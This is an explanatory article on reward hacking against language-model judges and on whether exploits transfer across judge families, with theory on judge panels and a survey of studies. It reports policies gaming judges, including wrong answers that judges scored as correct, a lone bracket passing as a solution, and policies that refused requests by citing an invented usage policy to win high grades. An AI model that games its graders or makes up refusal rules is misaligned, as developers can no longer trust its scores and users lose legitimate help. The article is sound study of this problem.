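# Does a policy that fools one family of AI judges also fool an unrelated judge?

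## Judges, model families and how transfer is measured

A language-model judge is a language model that grades another language model's answers. Developers use judges where no program can check an answer and human graders would cost too much, as with essays, summaries and research reports, but they also use them to grade mathematics and code. Some judges are ordinary chat models with a grading prompt. Others are reward models, trained to output one number for the quality of a response. Many judges are *reference-free*, meaning they receive the question and an answer but no correct solution.

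Developers use these grades to compare finished models and to train new ones. The model being trained or selected is the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, and the judge whose scores guide that training or selection is the *training judge*. Every judge makes mistakes, so a policy can raise its score by producing more of the answers that its judge overrates. A score increase that comes from the judge's errors rather than from better answers is *judge exploitation*, which much of the literature calls reward hacking.

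A natural precaution is to add a second judge from a different model family, which is one developer's line of models, such as Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Suppose a policy trains against a Qwen judge. A Gemma judge that played no part in the training, called a *held-out judge*, then scores the same answers. If it rejects the bad answers that the Qwen judge has come to accept, the exploitation is easy to spot, and a panel of both judges might have prevented it. If it accepts them too, the exploit has *transferred*, and adding judges gives less protection than one would expect from their number.

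Some published studies appear to test whether a policy that fools one family of judges also fools an unrelated judge, but they measure something else. Most of the direct evidence comes from 2026 preprints on small open-weight models.

### How a score becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, the judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that recurs in this literature, the policy answers the same question several times. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the spread, and answers above the average gain probability at the expense of those below it. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used a bare version of this loop, with eight school-mathematics problems per step,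 eight answers to each, and no answer key. The judge's prompt contained a problem and a proposed solution and asked whether the final answer was correct, Yes or No. The reward was how strongly the judge leaned towards Yes, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

Rewards can also come from grades. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had judges grade responses from 0 to 9. The reward was the average of the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one.

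Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, built these pairs from a judge's verdicts alone. The policy wrote four answers to each training question, and each pair combined an answer the judge accepted with one it rejected. Questions on which the judge accepted all four answers, or none, therefore produced no pairs and could not contribute to training.

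In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score, without changing any weights. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) analyses judges under this kind of search, because even a small leftover error matters when the search selects for high scores. Suppose 2% of the policy's answers are wrong but get the judge's top score. A pool of 64 answers then contains at least one of them 73% of the time.

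The exploits that optimisation finds can look like reasonable solutions. At step 57 of one of Wang's runs, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, scored the solution 0.82 out of 1, which was enough to accept it. Other exploits do not resemble an answer at all. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied judges that can pass a lone opening curly bracket as a correct solution, even though the judges' prompt contains the reference answer.

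The basic pattern predates prompted judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimised policies against small reward models while a larger reward model stood in for human opinion. As the small models' scores climbed, the larger model's score first rose and then fell. This happened under both reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later work found the same inverted U in direct preference optimisation, which uses no separate reward model.

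### Three readings of the same answers

Telling a transferred exploit from real progress requires three measurements of the policy's answers, each taken before and after optimisation: the training judge's score, the held-out judge's score, and a *gold label*, a check of correctness that does not depend on any judge's opinion. A gold label can be an exact match with a known numerical answer or, for a program, a set of unit tests.

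| Training judge | Held-out judge | Gold label | Most natural interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| rises | rises | rises | Better answers, possibly with some exploitation on top |
| rises | rises | flat or falls | An exploit that transferred |
| rises | flat | flat or falls | An exploit confined to the training judge |
| rises | flat | rises | Better answers that the held-out judge fails to credit |

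Without the gold column, the top two rows would be identical, and we could not distinguish the desired outcome from the failure that the held-out judge was meant to catch.

Adding more judges of the same sort does not fix this, as a short proof by Afrin and Shihab shows. They treat each judge's score as the answer's true quality plus that judge's error. Adding any quantity to the true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged, even if the quantity varies from answer to answer. So if two judges both rate the trained policy's answers 10 points higher, the answers may be 10 points better, or they may be no better and both judges may share a new error of 10 points. Measuring how much the judges disagree does not help either, because subtracting one score from the other cancels any shared error. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence from outside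 the judges or an assumption about how their errors behave.

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) optimised a research agent's prompt against a composite score from language-model judges, then re-scored 12 held-out tasks with Claude Opus 4.8, a model from another developer. The gain over the starting prompt was 0.069 under the original judges and 0.129 under Claude. The paper fairly concludes that the improvement is not an artifact of the judges' provider family. This does not establish that the reports got better, since a flaw that both families overlook would produce the same two numbers. One author also labelled 48 citation pairs without seeing the judge's decisions, and Claude agreed with those labels on 91.1% of relevance decisions and 80.0% of decisions about factual support. This is evidence that Claude judges single citations tolerably well, which makes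 it more likely that the reports did improve. It does not show how much of the gain in the composite score a human would confirm.

Liu and colleagues describe a contrasting case. After training, their policies earned high marks from a second and a third judge by refusing the request and citing an invented usage policy that forbade it. Someone who saw only the scores would have counted this as a success.

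A "gold" score in this literature needs careful reading because it may come from another model. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, and Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Such a score is useful for measuring how far a policy has drifted from a stronger model's judgments, but the stronger model can also be fooled, as it was in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Zhou used a stricter measure, an exact-match check on the final answer that was kept out of all prompts and rewards and used only for the audit. Open-ended tasks have no such check, and human ratings are the nearest substitute.

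Even exact-match labels contain errors, and these inflate measured transfer. Wang's label used the number after a marker that the policy had learned to write or, if the marker was missing, the last number in the answer. When policies stopped writing the marker, the label sometimes picked up the wrong number. Among 300 answers that the training judge had accepted and the label had called wrong, 17 (5.7%) were correct, and 12 of those came from a single combination of policy and judge. A competent held-out judge will rightly accept such answers too, but each is then counted as a wrong answer that fooled both judges. This inflation matters most where real exploits are rare. Lyu and colleagues checked 200 responses by hand and agreed with their own checker on 195; the other five were correct answers in the wrong format.

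### Error rates and the judge–truth gap

With gold labels, we can measure two rates for a judge that accepts or rejects answers. The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and the *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of correct answers it accepts. The judge's *discrimination* is TPR − FPR. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often, however strict or lenient it is.

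Both rates depend on the judge's prompt and threshold as well as the model. Zhou tested Llama-3.1-8B as a judge of program code under two grading prompts. Under the strict prompt, it accepted none of the wrong programs but only 10% of the correct ones. Under the more balanced prompt, it accepted 92% of the wrong programs and 97% of the correct ones. The FPR rose from 0 to 0.92, but discrimination never exceeded 0.10, so the model was close to useless as a judge of code under either prompt. Wang removed some of this arbitrariness by setting each judge's threshold, before training began, at the point where it accepted 80% of the correct answers.

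The *judge–truth gap* is the judge's pass rate minus the policy's true accuracy: how much better the policy looks than it is. It follows from the two error rates. The judge passes a share TPR of the correct answers and a share FPR of the wrong ones, so

pass rate = accuracy × TPR + (1 − accuracy) × FPR.

Subtract accuracy from both sides. On the right, accuracy × TPR − accuracy equals −accuracy × (1 − TPR), which leaves

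pass rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × FPR − accuracy × (1 − TPR).

The gap is the share of all answers that the judge wrongly accepts, minus the share it wrongly rejects. These two kinds of error can cancel, so a small gap doesn't show that the judge is accurate. For example, if a policy is right half the time and the judge has an FPR of 0.30 and a TPR of 0.70, the gap is zero even though the judge is wrong about three answers in ten.

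Since the FPR cannot exceed 1, the gap cannot exceed 1 − accuracy, a limit that Zhou also derives. A policy that answers 90% of questions correctly can look at most 10 points better than it is, while one that answers 20% correctly can look up to 80 points better, so gaps from studies with different accuracies are hard to compare. This especially affects comparisons with Zhou's self-play study on school mathematics, which deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the policy's written reasoning.

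### Why the starting level matters

A held-out judge makes mistakes before any training has taken place, and a measure of transfer has to leave those out. The *fooled fraction*, which Wang uses, does so by dividing the rise in the FPR by the room that it had to rise:

fooled fraction = (FPR after − FPR before) / (1 − FPR before).

It is 0 if training changed nothing and 1 if the judge ends up accepting every wrong answer. A negative value means the policy's wrong answers fool the judge less often than they did at the start.

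In an invented example, a policy answers 40% of questions correctly both before and after training, and both judges accept 90% of the correct answers throughout.

| Invented example | FPR before | FPR after | Fooled fraction | Pass rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.54 → 0.84 | 0.60 → 0.10 |
| Held-out judge | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.60 → 0.66 | 0.50 → 0.40 |

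The fooled fraction is 0.50 / 0.70 = 0.71 for the training judge and 0.10 / 0.60 = 0.17 for the held-out judge. The judge–truth gap grows from 0.14 to 0.44 under the training judge and from 0.20 to 0.26 under the held-out judge.

The share of wrong answers that an unrelated judge accepts after training overstates transfer, because the judge already accepted some wrong answers before training. In an example where 600 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the unrelated judge accepts 300 of the wrong answers (50%) after training, but it accepted 240 wrong answers before. Training added 60 for this judge, compared with 300 for the judge used in training. Some of the exploit transferred in this example, but most of it did not.

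Lyu and colleagues take a similar precaution. They measure the share of outputs that show a given pattern, are wrong and still pass the judge. They count the pattern as exploited only once that share is at least 5 percentage points above its level at step 0 in two consecutive evaluations.

The fooled fraction is unstable for judges that were lenient from the start. An FPR rise from 0.90 to 0.95 gives a fooled fraction of 0.50, and so does a rise from 0.10 to 0.55, though the judge accepts only 5 more wrong answers per hundred in the first case and 45 more in the second. The starting FPR should therefore be reported alongside it. The fooled fraction can also rise without any exploitation. If training fixes the easy problems, the remaining wrong answers belong to harder problems, and a judge may accept more of them. Wang checked for this by recomputing the fooled fraction on 324 problems that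 the policies had got wrong in every sample at the start, and the values were close to those on all problems.

A control run, which repeats the training with the gold label as the reward and changes nothing else, helps show whether the training recipe could have improved the policy at all. In Wang's control run, the policy with 1.5 billion parameters gained about 5 points of accuracy on fresh problems, so the judges were the reason its accuracy stayed flat when they supplied the reward. The policy with 0.5 billion parameters made no detectable gain even with the gold reward, so its flat accuracy under the judges is little evidence about them, although the rise in their false positives is still informative.

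### What "unrelated" requires

Two judges with different names may have learned from the same source. A test of transfer to an unrelated judge should meet at least three conditions: the training judge and the held-out judge come from different developers, neither model was derived from the other by fine-tuning or distillation (training on another model's outputs), and the two did not learn to judge from the same labels.

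An experiment on a related problem shows that a model's descent can matter much more than its name. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small "student" models on text from GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash and had judges compare the students. Their leakage score measures how much more often a judge prefers the student of its own line than the average of the two judges would predict. When the same model generated the text and judged the students, the score was 23.6%. They then trained a Mistral model on GPT-4o's or Gemini's text, had it write new text, and trained a fresh Mistral student on that. The student's immediate teacher now had a different name and developer from the judge, but the score was still 19.3% with the original instructions and 22.3% with new ones.

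The effect was smaller when the judges were siblings of the students' teacher models. When GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the score was 8.9%, and with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro it was 2.8%. Li and colleagues attributed the drop between these two scores to differences in architecture and training data. The older models are presumably also weaker judges, and the comparison does not isolate that effect. The experiment also concerns a judge's preference for the style of its own descendants, whereas transfer concerns the errors that two judges share. It supports the narrower point that preferences follow lines of descent between models, including some that the models' names don't reveal.

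Judges commonly derive from more than one model family. Lyu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its R1 model, and a verifier fine-tuned from it. Assigning either to a single family would be arbitrary. Liu and colleagues used training judges and an evaluating judge from different developers, Qwen3 models and gpt-oss-120b. But the Qwen3 judges had learned to grade from gpt-oss-120b's labels, and those that reasoned before grading had also learned from its written reasoning. A policy that fools such a judge has therefore practised on an imitation of the evaluator. GPT-4.1, which also scored the policies, comes from OpenAI, as gpt-oss-120b does. Both gave strikingly high scores, but those scores don't show whether the policies would fool an unrelated judge.

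The held-out judge's similarity to the policy also matters, because models tend to favour text like their own. Afrin and Shihab cite this self-preference as a reason why a held-out judge may not be an independent measure of quality. Training can also create such a similarity. When trained with a Llama judge, some of Wang's Qwen policies replaced their original way of marking the final answer with a phrase common in Llama's own output.

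Most developers do not disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot verify that two judges are completely independent, and large models learn from overlapping parts of the web anyway. "Unrelated" can therefore only mean that two judges have no known developer, ancestor model or labels in common. Whether they make different mistakes has to be measured separately.

### Re-scoring, retraining and reselecting

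Three kinds of experiment get reported as evidence that exploits carry over between judges. Only one of them tests it.

*Re-scoring* means giving a second judge the answers of a policy that trained against a different judge, with no further optimisation. If the second judge's FPR on those answers has risen since the start of training, the exploit has transferred. Some experimenters re-score all of the policy's wrong answers, while others re-score only those that fooled the training judge. Judges tend to wrongly accept some of the same answers even before the policy is trained, so the second judge will accept a higher share of the restricted set from the start. The baseline therefore needs the same restriction.

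*Retraining* trains a new policy against the second judge. If that judge also ends up accepting wrong answers, the experiment shows a general vulnerability, but not whether one exploit works on both judges, because the new policy may have found a different one. For example, *QUBRIC* (2026), a study of training with written grading criteria, swapped the judge that supplied the rewards, kept the data, starting policy and settings fixed, and trained again. A separate evaluation judge rated the resulting policies as comparable in quality. This result is useful for choosing a training judge, but it does not show how one judge scores answers that were optimised for another.

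A judge can be very easy to exploit through direct training and still be largely unaffected by exploits learned against other judges. In Wang's experiments, policies trained directly against Llama-3.2-3B reached fooled fractions of about 0.83 and 0.80, for the smaller and the larger policy. When Wang used the same Llama judge to re-score wrong answers that had fooled a Qwen judge with 1.5 billion parameters, the fooled fractions were 0.05 and −0.18. Answers that had fooled the larger Qwen judges reached somewhat higher fractions, from 0.07 to 0.36, but some of that came from correct answers that the gold label had wrongly marked as incorrect. These are small models on one task with two to four runs per combination, and Zhou's self-play study found stronger transfer, but the distinction between direct exploitation and transfer does not depend on the exact figures.

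*Reselecting* is the best-of-N counterpart of retraining, and it is easier to mistake for a transfer test because all the judges work on the same pool of answers. Zhou had a small Qwen model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and each judge picked its favourite for each problem. When the same Qwen model was the judge, its favourites looked 59 points better than unit tests showed them to be. A Gemma judge's favourites looked 52 points better. Selection can clearly exploit both judges, but this doesn't test transfer, because the Gemma judge chose its own favourites, which may be different programs from the Qwen judge's. A transfer test on such a pool would give the Qwen judge's picks to the Gemma judge and compare how often it accepts the wrong ones with how often it accepts wrong programs drawn at random.

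Re-scoring is the right experiment if the second judge will audit for policies that have learned to fool the training judge, and retraining or reselecting is right if it will replace the training judge. The papers' terms do not always distinguish these experiments. Wang calls some judges "held-out", as do Lyu and colleagues, although policies trained directly against them. "Held-out" here means that the judges were not used to design a rule for predicting exploitation, and the "transfer" that Lyu and colleagues test is whether that rule works on new judges.

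## Theory: when several judges protect and when they share the error

Whether an exploit transfers and whether a panel of judges prevents it both depend on how much the judges' mistakes overlap. We can calculate this dependence exactly for idealised judges, but real training breaks some of the assumptions, so the results mainly show which quantities matter.

### How many judges a panel is worth

Take J judges that score the same answers, and treat each score as the answer's true quality plus an error. Suppose each judge's errors have mean zero and variance σ² over the policy's answers, and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. Judges that err identically have ρ = 1, and judges that err independently have ρ = 0. The sum of the J errors then contains J variance terms of σ² and J(J − 1) covariance terms of ρσ². Dividing by J² gives the variance of the error in the ensemble's mean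 score:

σ² (1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J).

For independent judges this is σ²/J. A correlated panel has the same variance as some smaller independent panel, and the size of that smaller panel is the *effective number of judges*:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

Three judges whose errors correlate at ρ = 0.3 count as 3/1.6, or about 1.9, independent judges. Ten count as 2.7 and a hundred as 3.3. Adding more judges can never raise this number above 1/ρ, or about 3.33, because averaging does not remove the error they share. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a mean error correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers on a benchmark of preference pairs, which would put the limit at about 2.4.

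### What disagreement reveals

Afrin and Shihab also consider a panel of J judges in which each judge's error is the sum of a shared part c and a part u specific to that judge. Averaging the scores reduces only the contribution of u, so the variance of the mean's error is Var(c) + Var(u)/J. They measure disagreement as the average squared distance between the judges' scores and the panel's mean. Its expected value is (J − 1)/J × Var(u), which does not depend on c.

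The following two invented panels have three judges each.

| Invented panel | Var(c) | Var(u) | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared errors | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Mostly separate errors | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.53 | 0.87 |

The two averages are equally unreliable, though the judges on one panel disagree thirteen times as much as those on the other. A developer who chose the panel that agrees more would gain no accuracy and would have less room to improve, because adding judges can reduce the variance of its average only to 0.5, compared with 0.1 for the other panel.

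A shared error and true quality affect the scores in the same way, so no statistic computed from the scores alone can separate them. For three judges with ρ = 0.3, the scores fit an effective number of judges of 1.9 and of 3 equally well.

Estimating ρ requires an outside measure of quality, and noise in that measure makes the judges' errors look more correlated than they are. Suppose the measure has an independent error with variance τ². Subtracting the measure from each judge's score adds τ² to each judge's apparent error variance and to the covariance of each pair. With σ² = 1, ρ = 0.3 and τ² = 0.5, the apparent correlation is 0.8/1.5 = 0.53, and the three judges seem equivalent to 1.5 independent judges instead of 1.9.

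Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures with independent errors solve this problem. Their method computes the judges' errors against each measure separately, then takes the covariance between the two sets of errors, which cancels the noise. They find this approach most credible when the measures work by different mechanisms, such as an exact answer check and a held-out judge. If both measures are language models, they may share errors with each other or with the panel, and then the correction fails.

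### Searching for the highest score

The variance describes a typical answer, but exploitation concerns the answer that wins. Suppose the policy writes K candidates and the system keeps the one with the highest mean score. Afrin and Shihab assume that the mean's error has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. In symbols, the average of exp(λ × error) is at most exp(λ²v/2) for every λ. The exponential of the largest of K errors is at most the sum of all K exponentials, so its average is at most K exp(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ, the average largest error is at most

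(log K)/λ + λv/2,

and the λ that makes this smallest gives √(2v log K), with natural logarithms.

The winner's error can't exceed the largest error among the candidates, so on average the panel overstates the winner's quality by at most √(2v log K), plus any amount by which it overrates every answer to that question. This shared overrating makes the policy look better but does not change which answer wins. The winner also scored at least as high as the truly best candidate, so its quality can fall short of that candidate's by no more than the difference between their errors, which averages at most 2√(2v log K).

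For σ = 1 and K = 16, the bound on overstatement is 2.35 for one judge, 1.72 for three judges with ρ = 0.3, and 1.36 for three independent judges. A panel's bound reaches the single judge's 2.35 when the number of candidates equals 16 raised to the power of the panel's effective number of judges. That is 181 candidates for the three correlated judges and 4,096 for the three independent ones. Adding judges raises this number, but when the judges are correlated it has a limit, which is about 10,300 candidates for ρ = 0.3.

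These figures are upper bounds, so the actual overstatement may be smaller. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations with normally distributed errors, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound.

The condition on the tails matters because the measured variance can be too small a value for v. Suppose 2% of answers contain a flaw that adds 5 points to every judge's score, and the judges are otherwise exact. The variance of the error is 0.49, and with K = 64 the formula then gives a bound of 2.0. The average largest error is 3.5, since nearly three pools in four contain a flawed answer. A v large enough to cover this tail is about 3.1, but it raises the bound to 5.1, which is more than the flaw can add. Before training, an exploit is a rare, large error like this one, so the theory gives a bound that is either wrong or too loose to be useful.

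### One plausibility signal or several features

Many panels vote instead of averaging. Zhou argues that no sensible voting rule can protect a panel whose judges all respond to how plausible an answer looks. In Zhou's model, every wrong answer has a plausibility s. A judge's probability of accepting the answer never falls as s rises, and the judges decide independently for a given s. Zhou considers *monotone* rules, such as unanimity and majority voting, under which an additional vote to accept never changes the panel's decision from accept to reject.

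To see why these rules fail, suppose each judge has a fixed random number between 0 and 1 and accepts whenever its acceptance probability is at least that number. Raising s can then only turn rejections into acceptances. Under a monotone rule, an extra acceptance never changes the panel's decision from accept to reject, so the panel's acceptance probability cannot fall as s rises. If every judge's acceptance probability approaches 1, the panel's does too.

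In an invented example, half of the wrong answers are plausible. Each of three judges accepts a plausible wrong answer with probability 0.8 and an implausible one with probability 0.2. Training then makes all the wrong answers plausible.

| Rule (invented example) | FPR before | FPR after |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| All three accept | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| At least two accept | 0.50 | 0.90 |
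| At least one accepts | 0.74 | 0.99 |

Every rule for combining the judges' verdicts gets worse at once. Unanimity is also weaker from the start than it appears. Three independent judges, each with a false positive rate of 0.50, would jointly accept only 0.125 of the wrong answers, but Zhou proves that when judges share a common signal, the joint rate is always at least as high as the independent one.

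The proposition is weaker than "no escape" suggests when the judges' acceptance rates stay below 1. In the example, requiring unanimity still rejects about half of the wrong answers after training, and ten such judges would jointly accept only 11% of them. But if each judge independently accepts 90% of correct answers, all ten accept only 35%, so how far a developer can rely on strictness depends on how many correct answers they can tolerate losing.

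The assumption of a single common signal is a more serious problem, because it presupposes that unrelated judges respond to the same thing, which is the question at issue. Zhou offers some evidence for it. After self-play, judges from three families unanimously accepted 55% of the policy's wrong answers, compared with the 47% expected from independent judges with the same individual acceptance rates. The errors coincided more often than chance predicts, but the figure would have been high anyway because two of the three judges had become so lenient.

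Judges may also fail together because some questions are harder than others, even if they share no preference for a particular kind of wrong answer. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of FaultTolerant Software* recounts a similar result for several versions of a program run side by side. Eckhardt and Lee showed that the versions cannot fail independently if some inputs are harder than others.

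Suppose instead that two judges respond to different features. Judge A accepts any wrong answer that is brief, and judge B accepts any wrong answer that ends with a worked check. Each feature appears in half of the policy's wrong answers. We assume that compatible features occur independently at first, while incompatible features never occur together, so every wrong answer has exactly one. The table compares these two cases with one in which both judges accept the same feature.

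| What fools the judges (invented) | B's FPR after training against A alone | Both accept, after training against both |
|---|---|---|
| The same feature | 0.50 → 1 | 0.50 → 1 |
| Two compatible features | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.25 → 1 |
| Two incompatible features | 0.50 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

With incompatible features, each judge alone accepts half of the wrong answers, but the two together reject all of them. Their joint acceptance rate is 0, whereas independence would give 0.25. Zhou's inequality fails here because a change that makes one judge more likely to accept makes the other less likely to. Littlewood reached the equivalent result for redundant systems in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*: when designers force the components to differ, the system can in theory fail less often than it would if the components failed independently.

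Compatible features are probably the more worrying case for developers. An exploit learned against A does not transfer to B at all, so a held-out B would catch it, but a policy trained against both judges can learn both features and fool both judges completely. A low transfer rate is therefore reassuring for a developer who keeps B as an auditor, but it does not show that adding B to the reward would have prevented the exploitation.

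### Adding judges has two opposed effects

Adding judges to the training reward makes exploits harder to find, because an answer must fool more judges. But the exploits that training does find work on several families of judges, so they are more likely to fool other judges, including the held-out one.

Adding training judges can make exploits rarer but more likely to fool a held-out judge, and these effects can offset each other. In a hypothetical example, training against one judge finds an exploit with probability 0.6, and the exploit fools the held-out judge with probability 0.3. The chance of an exploit that the held-out judge misses is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. With three training judges, the probability of finding an exploit drops to 0.3, but the probability that it fools the held-out judge rises to 0.7, so the chance of a missed exploit is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The panel halves exploitation but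 slightly increases undetected exploitation. If the panel had cut the probability of finding an exploit to 0.2, the chance of a missed exploit would have been 0.14, and both probabilities would have been lower than with one judge.

The audit still has some value even in the unfavourable version. Suppose the held-out judge passes every policy that has no exploit. Out of 100 policies trained against one judge, 58 pass the audit, and 18 of those (31%) have an exploit. Out of 100 trained against three judges, 91 pass, and 21 of those (23%) have one. A policy that passes is therefore less likely to have an exploit if it was trained against three judges, although more policies with exploits pass in total.

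Which effect is larger can depend on how hard the policy searches. In a simple example, one possible exploit in ten is general and fools a given judge with probability 0.9, while the other nine are narrow and each fool a given judge with probability 0.1. Within each kind, judges respond independently. An exploit that fools one training judge is as likely to be narrow as general, so it fools a new judge half the time. An exploit that fools three training judges is almost certainly general and fools a new judge 89% of the time, but only 7% of possible exploits fool all three, compared with 18% that fool a single judge.

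In this model, a policy that tries a single exploit fools both the training judges and the held-out judge 9% of the time with one training judge and 6.6% of the time with three. If it can try 20 exploits and keeps the first that fools the training judges, the rates are 49% with one training judge and 70% with three. The larger panel leads to fewer undetected exploits when the policy can make fewer than about eight attempts, and to more when it can make more. Nobody knows the real mix of general and narrow exploits or how many a training run effectively tries, so we can't tell from theory alone whether a larger panel would help in practice.

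Research on image classifiers supports the claim that exploits of several models generalise better. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) altered images to make classifiers give them a chosen wrong label. Images altered against one classifier drew that label from another in at most 4% of cases, while images altered against four classifiers drew it from a fifth in 11% to 46%. In *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) derived a bound on how far an altered image falls short of the most transferable one. The bound tightens as the attacked models become more numerous and less dependent on one another, so a diverse panel, which developers would choose for protection, may also produce exploits that transfer better to other judges. But the main theorem assumes that the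 unseen classifier comes from the same distribution as the attacked ones, and developers hope that an unrelated judge does not.

### Training changes the answers that the theory describes

Best-of-K search doesn't change the policy's weights, so errors measured beforehand still describe the candidates. Afrin and Shihab extend their bound to a search that uses earlier scores, but only if the next answer's error still has mean zero and equally light tails given everything so far. Training tends to violate this condition because it makes overrated answers more likely, which raises the average error above zero. Afrin and Shihab therefore exclude full policy training from their guarantee where calibration fails in this way.

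*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) measures how far training has moved the policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained and the starting policy. The divergence is 0 if the two policies give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they move apart. If the reward has light tails under the starting policy, with variance parameter σ², training can raise the average reward by at most √(2σ² KL). The same inequality holds if the panel's error replaces the reward. At a divergence of 20, it would limit the average overstatement to 6.3 for one judge with σ = 1 and to 4.6 for three such judges with ρ = 0.3. Best-of-K selection would need over a billion candidates to move the policy that far.

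Such a bound still holds after the policy changes, but it requires the tails under the starting policy to be light even among answers that this policy almost never writes, which a developer cannot check by sampling. Similarly, a developer measures the correlation ρ between the judges' errors on the answers at hand, but the protection depends on how the judges behave on the answers that training will reach. Two judges may both accept the first exploit that training finds even if their errors on ordinary answers are nearly independent, or disagree about it even if those errors are highly correlated.

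## Observation: do judges from different families make the same mistakes?

Researchers can measure the overlap in models' errors without training a policy. They give several models the same items, compare the answers with gold labels and count how often the models are wrong on the same item. In these tests, models from different developers make many of the same mistakes, and choosing judges from different families removes only part of the overlap. However, most of the tests use multiple-choice or classification tasks, in which the models answer questions themselves instead of grading another model's work.

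### Models that answer the same questions

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They left out questions that either model got right, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by both being right. The answers came from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's (349 models, 12,032 questions) and Stanford's HELM (71 models, 14,042 questions). Averaged over all pairs of models, agreement was 42.3% on Hugging Face and 60% on HELM. Random choice among the wrong options would give 12.7% on Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, and 33.3% on HELM, where they have four.

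This baseline overstates how much the models' origins make them alike, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Two strangers would probably also pick the same wrong option more than a third of the time.

Kim and colleagues regressed each pair's agreement on the models' characteristics to see which models agree most. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to a pair's agreement, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. Moving both models from average accuracy to one standard deviation above it added 5.0. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, while the same increase in accuracy added 13.5. Two strong models from different developers therefore tended to share more errors on HELM than two average models from the same developer.

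Mistakes in the answer key could produce part of this pattern. When the key is wrong, two good models may both give the right answer and be counted as sharing an error. If 3% of the questions had wrong keys, those questions could make up as much as 30% of the recorded errors of a model that scores 90%, but at most 6% of the errors of a model that scores 50%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same link with accuracy using a different correction for chance. Their measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), is

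(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer when each samples its answer from its output probabilities. Expected agreement is the same probability for two independent models that put as much probability on the correct option, on average, as the models being compared, and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. For two models that put 70% on the correct one of ten options, expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 9 = 0.50. If they actually agree 65% of the time, CAPA is (0.65 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.30.

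Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with the models in its group that came from other developers. CAPA rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they concluded that difficulty does not explain the trend. Leaving out pairs from the same developer removes most pairs of closely related models, but not those in which one company trained its model on another's outputs.

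### Judges that label the same items

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine frontier models from seven families on 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judges decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they choose between two hypotheses. The gold label for these three is the majority vote of 100 human annotators. RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses, is the closest to the grading used to train a policy.

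Kohli scored each judge's answers 1 if wrong and 0 if right, then correlated the scores for every pair of judges. The table's last column gives the accuracy majority voting would reach if the judges kept their individual error patterns but erred independently on items of similar difficulty.

| Dataset | Mean error correlation | Effective votes out of 9 | Majority vote | Best single judge | Majority vote if independent |
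|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The RewardBench correlation is close to the 0.42 that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports for preference pairs. The best single judge matched or beat the panel on every dataset, but a developer needs gold labels to know which judge that is.

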